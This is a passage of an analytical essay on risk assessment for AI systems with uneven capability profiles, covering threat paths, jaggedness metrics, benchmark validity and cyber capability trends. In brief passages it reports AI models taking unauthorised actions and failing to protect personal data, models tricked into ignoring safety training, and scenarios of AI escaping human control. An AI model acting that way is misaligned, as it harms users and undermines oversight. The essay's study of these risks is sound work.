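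In either case, the ability that matters is the weakest one the path needs. Being bad at telling jokes, for example, does not make a system less able to carry out a cyberattack. Coey also expects people to design new sequences of work out of tasks that AI does well. A criminal could likewise choose a crime that fits the system's strengths.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding out which gaps matter. The assessor imagines one ability, piece of knowledge or kind of access at the highest level plausible for the system, and holds everything else fixed. If a new harm becomes possible, the system's present weakness in that area may be preventing it. This helps the assessor decide which improvements to watch for, although the result depends on how well they can imagine the consequences.

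### Why gaps protect differently against misuse and autonomous action

Some AI risks involve no clear attacker, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out, even though the phrase "threat model" suggests one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy, whereas a system would probably need several things at once to cause a catastrophe by itself, including capability, freedom to act, access to the outside world and the ability to keep going. They warn against multiplying the same list of factors for every kind of risk, and against treating evidence for one step as evidence for the whole path to harm.

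In cases of misuse, the attacker makes up for what the system lacks. They can discard its bad answers, do the steps it cannot do, or hire someone else to do them. A gap in the system's abilities protects the victims only if the attacker cannot fill or avoid it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take time to adopt new technology, but they accept that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it.

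Some gaps in a system's abilities help attackers. Coey calls it dangerous for a system to be good at explaining biological weapons but bad at judging whether the person asking means harm. Morris and colleagues give the related example of a model that is strong at cyberattacks but easy to trick into ignoring its safety training. Someone who assumed that weaknesses make a system safer would underestimate the danger of both.

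When a system acts by itself, gaps in its abilities offer more protection. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven system may be a specialist that cannot carry out a complicated plan across several fields without people. Such a system would "arguably" pose less risk of escaping human control than a more even one, partly because people would probably supervise it more closely. They call for research to test this. Transformer argues that narrow systems can be dangerous, but accepts that loss of control depends on general intelligence.

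The five-step example supports them, since the uneven system succeeds only 16% of the time without help. But a system can depend on people who don't supervise it. The consultants in the Boston Consulting Group experiment could check GPT-4's advice on the brand case, but many still followed it to the wrong conclusion. An employee who carries out the one step an AI cannot, without knowing what the step is for, helps complete the task but adds no safeguard.

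The length of a plan is also less of an obstacle than it once was. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built a computer operating system for about $900. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticised the announcement sharply, noting that the "single prompt" behind the project ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run. But they accepted that the project added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. This concession is significant because Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the five authors, are among the best-known sceptics of rapid AI progress.

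Gaps in ability can also cause harm directly, even without an attacker or a rebellious machine. Morris and colleagues call one version of this the "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman ability in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to use it safely. It might pursue a narrow goal effectively without anticipating the consequences. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to look for such combinations, where a system's strengths make its weaknesses more dangerous. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly warns that "mundane unreliability" could itself cause severe harm.

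Some evidence suggests that such unreliability is common. According to arachnemag, Rabanser and colleagues found in *AI's Reliability Gap* that two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, committed safety violations of medium or high severity on 6% and 12% of tasks respectively. These included taking unauthorised actions and failing to protect personal data. Newer models have replaced both, so the figures are weak evidence of today's error rates, but they do show why a weakness doesn't necessarily make a system safer. A system with poor judgement about what it is allowed to do might be worse at a takeover that requires patience but more likely to wipe a company's records by accident.

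### What the failures reveal about AI systems

Some researchers see these failures mainly as evidence of what kind of thing an AI system is. Mitchell describes a test in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Their size doesn't affect the total, but several models did much worse with such details added. Mitchell concludes that if these systems have any internal model of the world, it is not like ours.

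That seems right, but a system does not have to think as we do to be dangerous. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to find, and that proof is correct whether or not Claude understands numbers as a mathematician does. Likewise, a working cyberattack would do harm whether or not the system understood it as a person does. Mitchell does not claim that the failures make AI safe, and she calls what we do not know about these systems dangerous. Her evidence better supports testing each step of a threat path separately, because success at one step may not carry over to a similar one.

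Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more reassuring lesson. They consider AI a "normal technology" that people can and should keep under control, as they have electricity and the internet. In their view, a persistent gap between what AI can do and how reliably it does it slows its spread into important work. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because every mistake on the road could have serious consequences. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) expect that until at least 2029, rare but stubborn errors will keep AI unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability.

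Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer to the Golem Problem is that before anyone lets a system make important decisions, it has to perform well on less important ones. A system without common sense would fail at this stage. If a robot sent to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible" ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

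The answer works well for a system that is bad at everything or fails often. It works less well for an uneven one, because it assumes that success on small tasks predicts success on large ones, which Mitchell's evidence undermines. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed highly accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. They fairly present this failure as a reason why hospitals and other cautious institutions adopt AI slowly, but the tool had already reached patients.

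Criminals don't have to pass such tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and would put the main defences elsewhere, in email filters, better-protected computers and checks on orders for biological materials. These defences break a threat path at a step the attacker cannot avoid, whatever the AI is good at. They also say they worry more about people using AI for their own ends than about AI escaping control. If they are right, the risks that deserve most attention are those in which a person can make up for the system's weaknesses, because those weaknesses then protect us least.

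## Charting the profile and measuring its unevenness

Once an assessor knows which abilities a harm requires, they need to measure how strong the system is at each. Drawing up a profile means choosing a list of abilities, a group of people to compare the system with, and a single scale to convert every score to. Each choice can change which abilities look like peaks.

### Choosing the abilities and the comparison group

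A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, is short enough to fit on one chart. Morris and colleagues note that the leading theories of human thinking have about ten to twenty top-level categories, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes ten, including attention, learning and social cognition. But a list drawn from the study of people may leave out things only machines can do, and a high score for reasoning does not show whether a system can break into a network.

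Practical skills, such as coding or persuasion, are easier to connect to a threat path, and many benchmarks already measure them. But there are so many of these skills that an assessor has to pick a few and may struggle to justify the selection. One American database lists 232 work activities, and a European one lists about 14,000 skills.

Morris and colleagues' remaining option is to list what people use AI for. This is useful for studying the economy, although it shows effects only after they have begun. It is a poor way to judge danger, because a dangerous ability might hardly appear on a list of everyday uses.

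The natural place to start when assessing a particular harm is the practical skills on the threat path. Cognitive tests can then help explain why a system fails at a step, but Burnell and colleagues warn that these tests cannot replace testing the system on the whole job it will do.

The assessor also needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people. Data on average adults are easier to find, but Morris and colleagues think experts may be the better comparison where safety is at stake, such as expert programmers when the concern is cyberattacks. The right group depends on who might misuse the system. A system that finds software flaws better than the average adult could help a novice criminal but be useless to a gang that employs a professional.

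Even "average" needs a definition. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a sample of the whole population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, which makes "human-level" easier for AI to reach. The paper treats the choice of group as a convention, like the metre, as long as everyone is measured on the same scale. That is reasonable for comparing systems, but a claim such as "better than an expert" depends on which experts are meant.

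A system will also look weaker if researchers compare it with the experts' best attempt at each task rather than their average. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing AI experiments, used the best attempt as its baseline. It recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, paid each to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and had at least two of them attempt each task.

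### Putting every score on one scale

Morris and colleagues express each result as a distance from the human average. If x is the system's score on a task, μ the human average and σ the human standard deviation, then:

z = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

The fraction gives that distance in human standard deviations. The rest of the formula clips it, so that anything above C counts as C and anything below −C counts as −C. Morris and colleagues suggest C = 3. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across all N tasks:

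J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − mean z)² ]

One example uses two older Google models and two benchmarks. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15. The human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the model's z-score is (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives a z-score of −1.02.

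| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the scores. J fell because the newer model improved much more at its weaker task, though it also improved at its stronger one. A harm that required only mathematics would be slightly easier to cause with Gemini 3 Pro, and a harm that required both abilities would be much easier. Judging by these scores, the model with the more even scores is therefore the more dangerous of the two.

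J alone would not show this. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had instead got worse at mathematics, dropping from 1.99 to 0.80, J would have fallen to the same 0.91. Anyone using the index to track danger also needs to look at the individual scores.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. If an assessor added three more mathematics tests and Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 on each, its mean would rise from 1.38 to 1.93 and J would fall to 0.73, even though the model had not changed. Morris and colleagues use the two benchmarks only to illustrate the method and do not endorse them, and two tests could not describe a system in any case.

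The comparison groups in the example also differ. The mathematics baseline consists of people good enough to enter the competition, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the visual baseline does not consist of such experts. If ordinary adults averaged 1 out of 15 on AIME, with a standard deviation of 1.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be 8.1 standard deviations above them. The formula would clip this to 3, and the model's J would rise from 1.50 to 2.01.

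A different index measures whether a system's results are surprising given its results on similar tasks. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of language models playing strategic games, predicts a model's strength at each game from its strength at games with similar features, and calls the typical gap between predicted and actual strength "local jaggedness". A model that gets steadily worse as games become more complex would have a high J but little local jaggedness. For someone testing a threat path, local jaggedness may be the more useful warning, because it shows how well a result on one task predicts the result on a similar one. However, it is hard to measure. When the researchers split the data for nine models into random halves, the two rankings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.57.

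### What ceilings hide

Without clipping, one extreme result could dominate the index, and a task that no human can do might produce an infinite score. But clipping also hides how far a system's best abilities exceed human ones, which someone judging danger most wants to know. If a system's hacking ability rose from three to ten standard deviations above that of expert hackers, its clipped score would stay the same, and so would the mean and J. Morris and colleagues suggest tying the limit to a meaningful human level, such as the 99.9th percentile, or using medians, which are less sensitive to extremes. A simpler precaution is to clip the scores when calculating J but publish the unclipped scores alongside it.

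The limit of 3 has no effect in the Gemini example, because even a perfect score would be worth only 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. A system with perfect marks on both would have a J of 0.47, which would reflect only the difficulty of the tests. AIME also cannot distinguish a model that solves 15 school competition problems from one that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a much lower ceiling. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10% of the total score.

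| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

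The profile is good at exposing gaps, such as both models' inability to store new memories from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores because the total can hide such a failure. But the profile cannot show how far an ability exceeds that of a proficient adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so any later advance would not raise its score.

The ten scores are more uneven for GPT-5 than for GPT-4, with the standard deviation rising from 2.7 points to 3.1, whereas Google's newer model was less uneven than its older one on its two tests. The models come from different companies and the units differ, but the contrast is a reason to distrust any general claim about the trend that doesn't specify the tasks.

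### Measuring abilities by how hard the tasks are

A percentage score depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as on the system. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, separate these two effects. They wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand a question can make, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. They then had GPT-4o use the guides to label 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, creating a collection called ADeLe. GPT-4o's labels agreed well with those of five human judges.

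The researchers tested 15 language models on the questions. For each kind of demand, they plotted how often a model succeeded as the level rose. At each level they counted only questions whose other demands were no higher, so that they would not mistake a failure of logic for a lack of knowledge. A model's ability on each kind of demand is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

Measuring a model's abilities and a task's demands on the same scale can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. One small model scored 90.5% on school mathematics problems and 13.3% on hard olympiad problems. Either score alone would give a misleading picture of its mathematical ability. On the ADeLe scales, its quantitative reasoning is 4.5, well above the level of about 2 that a typical school problem requires but close to what the olympiad problems require.

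Zhou and colleagues also used the labels to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. When they compared a question the model had got right with one it had got wrong, their predictor gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 81% for kinds of task the predictor had not seen before and 75% for new benchmarks.

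An assessor could label the steps of a threat path in the same way and look for the ones a system could complete. But the method is weakest at high ability levels, where dangerous peaks would be. ADeLe has very few good questions at level 5 or above, so its highest ability estimates extrapolate a curve beyond most of the data. It also covers only text, not images or robots.

Success half the time is also an odd standard for danger, because an attacker who can retry may need to succeed only once in ten attempts. The whole curve is more informative than that single number, because some curves fall more steeply than others. The curve for attention is steep, so a model rarely succeeds much above its measured level. The curve for knowledge of social science is flatter, and a model may still succeed fairly often on questions that are nominally too hard for it.

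The ADeLe Team, which developed these scales, argues that the profiles by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Burnell and colleagues cannot predict performance well because they lack a common scale of difficulty. The team is promoting its own method, but its results on new benchmarks provide some support for the criticism. It also says that the initial list of abilities matters little as long as researchers check how well the list predicts real results. This may be true of ordinary questions, but the check would miss a hazardous ability that none of the questions require.

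### How abilities combine

Most tasks draw on several abilities at once, so a profile is of limited use without some rule for combining them. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, extend Zhou and colleagues' method to help employers decide which work to give to AI. For each ability that a question requires, they subtract the level required from the system's own level to get a margin. They then pool the margins with a "soft-min" formula:

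pooled margin = −(1/τ) × log(average of exp(−τ × margin))

The number τ controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When it is close to zero, the formula gives a plain average. When it is very large, only the weakest ability counts. Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1, an intermediate value that still lets a serious weakness dominate the result.

Suppose a question requires three abilities, and a system's margins are 3, 3 and −2. If the constant the study adds to every result is set to zero, a plain average gives a 79% chance of success, the soft-min gives 29%, and the weakest ability alone gives 12%. Assessors who agree on a system's abilities could therefore disagree about whether it is dangerous if they use different rules.

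There is still little evidence for τ = 1. Prunty and colleagues chose it because it worked well at recovering the profiles of 20 simulated systems, whose answers they had generated with the same formula. They leave testing whether real tasks behave this way to later work. They use the soft-min only to infer a system's abilities from its answers. To judge how well the system suits a job, they use a geometric mean, which lets strengths compensate for weaknesses more easily. Someone assessing a threat path should not assume that either rule is right for it.

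Six models from Google and OpenAI had similarly shaped profiles when tested with this method. They were strongest at factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest at planning actions, working out how to use objects, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. The best models stood out mainly for planning and for combining information. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning, against 2.37 for the next best. If this pattern holds more widely, two systems with equal knowledge of a dangerous subject could differ greatly in how well they carry out a long plan.

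Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees which abilities their work required. Planning, memory and language came up in almost every activity, so Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities. This stable ranking is useful to employers, but it may not hold for crime. A threat path can depend on a specialised skill that office work hardly uses, and a system that ranks low for office work could rank first for that skill.

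Tools and other workarounds also make a system's abilities harder to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a model uses one ability to cover for the lack of another, for example by rereading a huge amount of text because it cannot form lasting memories. They object that these workarounds create an illusion of general ability. That is fair when the aim is to define general intelligence, but a cyberattack does the same harm whether or not the model used a workaround to carry it out.

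Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, which is clearly the better approach for judging danger. Prunty and colleagues tested models without such tools, and acknowledge that software that tracks what is happening in the background could make up for a model's poor grasp of objects it cannot see. A profile of a model tested alone may therefore show gaps that disappear once someone connects the model to other software.

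### How benchmarks mislead

A profile depends on the tests behind it, and many tests do not measure what their names suggest. The ADeLe Team lists 14 benchmarks and finds that nine adequately measure none of the abilities their designers claimed. To measure an ability adequately, a benchmark's questions had to demand enough of that ability and vary enough in difficulty. One test of medical calculation mainly measured whether a model could find the relevant details in a patient's notes. A model that failed it might still be able to do the calculations, so its failure would not be evidence that it was incapable of a harm requiring them.

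A high score can be equally misleading if the model saw the questions, or close copies of them, during training, which is known as contamination. The usual sign is that the score drops when someone rewords the questions, a check that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Burnell and colleagues would keep the questions private. Zhou and colleagues look for questions of a very common type, and suspect contamination in the SAT, an American college entrance exam on which GPT-4o scored 98.3%. Contamination usually makes a system look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. But if a step on a threat path consists of recalling a published procedure, a model that has memorised the procedure can do that step.

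*HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images and found that 52 gave no human baseline. Without a human average and standard deviation, nobody can calculate a system's z-score relative to people, so a chart that includes such a benchmark relies on an unstated guess about human performance.

A very small human baseline causes subtler problems. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested leading models in July on visual tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6% right, while three people averaged 96.1% and all scored above 94%. The gap is clearly large, but the three people's scores were so close together that GPT-5.5 would be about 48 human standard deviations below their average. That figure depends almost entirely on how much three people happened to differ, so clipping the score to −3 does no harm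 here.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers who compare a model with people state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. A reader can then tell whether "better than experts" refers to fifty practising virologists or to three graduate students without internet access. If there was no human comparison, the report should explain why.

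The most serious fault in a profile is that it leaves out abilities nobody tested, and the scores don't show the gap. None of Burnell and colleagues' ten categories is a hazardous skill as such. Hendrycks and colleagues separate general intelligence from "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure. They note that strategically important kinds of AI like these may arrive before general intelligence does, so a general profile might give no warning of them. To find these gaps, an assessor has to go through the threat path and mark every ability it requires that the profile doesn't score, and should treat each one as unknown rather than weak.

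## Estimating a dangerous ability from general scores and from training

An assessor can make an informed guess about an untested ability on a threat path from the system's results on other tasks and from how the developer trained the system.

Many analysts sum up a model's results in a general capability score, one number that combines many benchmarks. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. It rests on the assumption that a model's expected score on any benchmark depends on only one fact about the model, its capability C:

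expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

Here D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

If the assumption were exactly true, an assessor could work out how often a model would succeed at a hazardous task from the task's difficulty and the model's general score.

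### How much one number captures

For ordinary benchmarks, the assumption works fairly well. Epoch AI compared the order in which models finish on different benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. (Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another.)

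Principal component analysis is a way to find how many numbers are needed to describe such a set of scores. The scores are arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst first looks for the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out the most. If all the weights are positive and similar in size, this sum is close to an ordinary average, and a model with a high value does well across the benchmarks. The analyst then looks for a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

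Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explains about half of the variation in the data behind the index, and that its weights are all positive. The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

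Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied a related method to 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. This is roughly what Epoch AI's correlations would lead one to expect. If every pair among K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first principal component accounts for this share:

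share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.72, the share is 75%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual share for people taking a range of mental tests at 40% to 60%.

A more practical test is to hide the scores on one benchmark and predict them from the others. Zhu (2026) did this in *One Capability or Many?* for four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. The study used 96 configurations of recent models, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two. A plain average of scores on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Describing each model with three numbers instead of one raised this to 81%, although the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods.

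That is a good result for a single average, but it probably overstates how well general scores predict dangerous abilities, because the eleven benchmarks always included the other three of the same kind. Someone assessing an unusual dangerous skill may not have scores from any similar test.

### Why the link looks stronger than it is

Nearly all abilities improve with time, so a model from 2026 will beat one from 2020 at almost anything. If a dataset includes both, scores on different benchmarks will correlate strongly, even if models released in the same month have very different strengths. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures.

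Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample was small enough that the true drop could be zero. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that, in older data, the dominant factor was largely a proxy for model size. Assessors usually have to compare a new model with its contemporaries, and the general score is less informative for that comparison than the headline correlations suggest.

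Krakauer argues that the general factor is also weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the next six months, and 64% after that, when developers began to train models to reason at length. But the last two groups contain only seven and four models, and when Krakauer pooled models from all periods, the share stayed above 90%. Zhu's larger and more recent sample still has one dominant factor.

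Krakauer also removed the general component from scores on five benchmarks and found that most pairs of benchmarks were then negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation hidden under the general trend, but the average is weak evidence for that. The component was almost an equally weighted average of the five scores, and subtracting an average from five scores leaves remainders that sum to zero. If those remainders vary equally, their average correlation must be −0.25, whatever the models are like. The individual pairs are more informative. For example, competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated. Specialisation may well be growing, but there are too few data here to settle it.

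### What the remainder means for danger

Even a strong correlation leaves room for a dangerous peak. Suppose that a general score and a hazardous ability have a correlation of 0.7 across models, and that both follow a bell curve. Among models with the same general score, the hazardous ability still varies, with a standard deviation of:

√(1 − 0.7²) = 0.71

Among models with the same general score, the spread of the hazardous ability is 71% of its spread among all models. A model with an exactly average general score therefore has about an 8% chance of being more than one standard deviation above the average of all models on the hazardous ability. An assessor who knew nothing about the model would have put the chance at 16%, so learning that its general score is average only halves that chance.

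Most assessors worry about more than one ability, so the last column below gives the chance of at least one such surprise among ten hazardous abilities, assuming the remainders are independent.

| Correlation with the general score | Chance for one ability | Chance for at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 73% |
| 0.7 | 8% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 10% |

Real hazardous abilities overlap, which lowers the figures in the last column, but deliberate training for one field can raise them. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low on Epoch's index despite being very capable in its field. A regulator who examined only models above some general score would miss such a model.

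General scores can also overestimate a hazardous ability. If the correlation between the two is 0.7, a model one standard deviation above average overall has about a 16% chance of being below average on the hazardous ability.

### Why correlated abilities can still be uneven

These correlations show that models rank in a similar order on different tests, but a model's abilities can still be uneven by human standards. For example, three models could be 2, 3 and 4 human standard deviations above the human average at programming, and 3, 2 and 1 below it at counting objects in a picture. Scores rise by the same amount from one model to the next on both tasks, so the correlation is exactly 1 and one component explains all the variation. Yet each model is five standard deviations better at programming than at counting.

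If every model had the same jagged profile, moved up or down as a whole, a general score would perfectly predict how the models rank on each ability, but it would not show which abilities had passed the human level. Analysts usually subtract the models' average score on each benchmark before looking for components, which discards the comparison with people. A general score can therefore help to estimate a hazardous ability only if someone has already tested other models on that ability and knows what level of danger went with each general score.

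Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already ruled out. On the hard picture version, eleven people scored 0.88 out of 1 without any record of their moves, while several models scored close to zero even with a full record. Eight of the ten models either showed no tendency to struggle in the same conditions as people or did relatively better where people struggled. Yet the benchmark scores of this kind of model seem to reflect one general ability.

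People and models are also hard to place on one scale, because no single ranking of difficulty suits both. Most people do far better on visual puzzles than on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. An extension of the Epoch index that includes groups of people uses four scales instead of one. As of August 2026, it ranked the best models above every human group on scientific knowledge, even panels of experts, but below human experts on abstract puzzles. The data are sparse, so the exact positions are uncertain.

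Work by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, shows the size of these differences most clearly. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared time horizons on nine benchmarks, using models released up to 2025. The best horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, mathematics and science questions, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen. METR later estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

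Today's models have much longer horizons, and METR warned that many of its estimates were rough. Still, the ratios show that a single number can hide hundredfold differences. A gap can also have a small cause. On one of the computer-use benchmarks, 75% of failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks, according to its creators. Better mouse-control software could remove such a gap almost at once.

### Cyber and biology scores compared with general ability

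Few studies directly compare a hazardous ability with a general score. *Safetywashing* (2024) did so using WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and found that models that were more capable overall scored higher on it. (The paper reports a strong negative correlation because it reverses the scoring, giving models more credit for knowing less.) The models it tested are now old, but one would expect a close link because answering questions about dangerous biology is much like answering the science questions that go into a general score. It is less clear how well general scores predict a model's ability to help with laboratory work.

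Cybersecurity offers a more recent comparison. The general Epoch index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a model could become much better at hacking with little effect on its general score. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore describes a separate cyber index, which adds 34 cyber benchmarks and uses a scale comparable to the general one. A model with a higher cyber score than general score does better on cyber tasks than expected from its other results. But the method forces both indices to rise at the same pace over the long run, so it can reveal a sudden jump in cyber ability but not whether cyber ability has been growing faster than general ability for years.

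The index showed a jump in spring 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations to help them secure their software, was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. An estimate of Mythos's cyber ability based on its release date would therefore have been far too low. But the trend covers only cyber ability, so these figures don't show whether Mythos was unusually good at hacking for a model of its general ability. It may have been ahead at other things too.

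Even "cyber ability" is too broad a term here. Epoch AI found that Mythos was a clear advance in exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working attack. It was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at that and the companies using Mythos were also spending far more on the search. An attacker who already had a list of unpatched flaws would have gained more from Mythos than one who had to find them.

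Over longer periods, cyber ability has kept close to general software ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a comparable figure of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. Lyptus Research used a similar method with ten security experts and got 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. But in November 2025 AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later beat the faster February trend. A software score is therefore a reasonable first guide to hacking ability, but it can be several months out of date for the newest models, which matter most.

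### Why abilities grow where they do

The way developers train models helps explain these jumps. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program rewards the attempts that succeed, and training makes whatever the model did in those attempts more likely. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that for a task to suit this kind of training, the model must be able to start again from the same point, make many attempts efficiently, and receive a reward for success. Math problems with checkable answers and coding tasks with pass-or-fail tests meet all three conditions. In a review of 2025 that Willison also quotes, Karpathy says models trained this way learned to break problems into intermediate steps without anyone showing them how.

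Tasks without an automatic check improve less directly. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* gives the example of a model that excels at programming but gets confused about whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Nobody has much reason to build a training exercise around such a question.

What developers choose to include in training also matters. METR points out that developers can turn any task a computer can grade into training material, so benchmarks tend to measure the kinds of task that models have practised. Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. Either one underlying ability drives all the scores, so that improving it raises them all (a "deep" world), or the abilities are separate and scores rise together only because developers pay to improve them all (a "contingent" world). Epoch AI leans slightly towards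 the second, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Since then, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude has found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. Whatever the cause, a developer's past priorities are not a safe guide to what its next model will be bad at.

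In the deep world, hazardous abilities rise with the general score whether or not anyone wants them to. In the contingent world, they grow mainly when a developer trains for them or for something very close to them. Hacking would probably grow in either world because it is so close to ordinary programming.

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner also begins with tasks that are hard to check, such as business strategy, whose results may take years to appear. She adds three other causes of unevenness. One is whether everything a task requires fits into text that a model can read, as a program's code does. A colleague's job managing grants at Georgetown University does not fit, because it depends on several awkward websites, partly outdated guidance, and knowing whom to ask for an exception.

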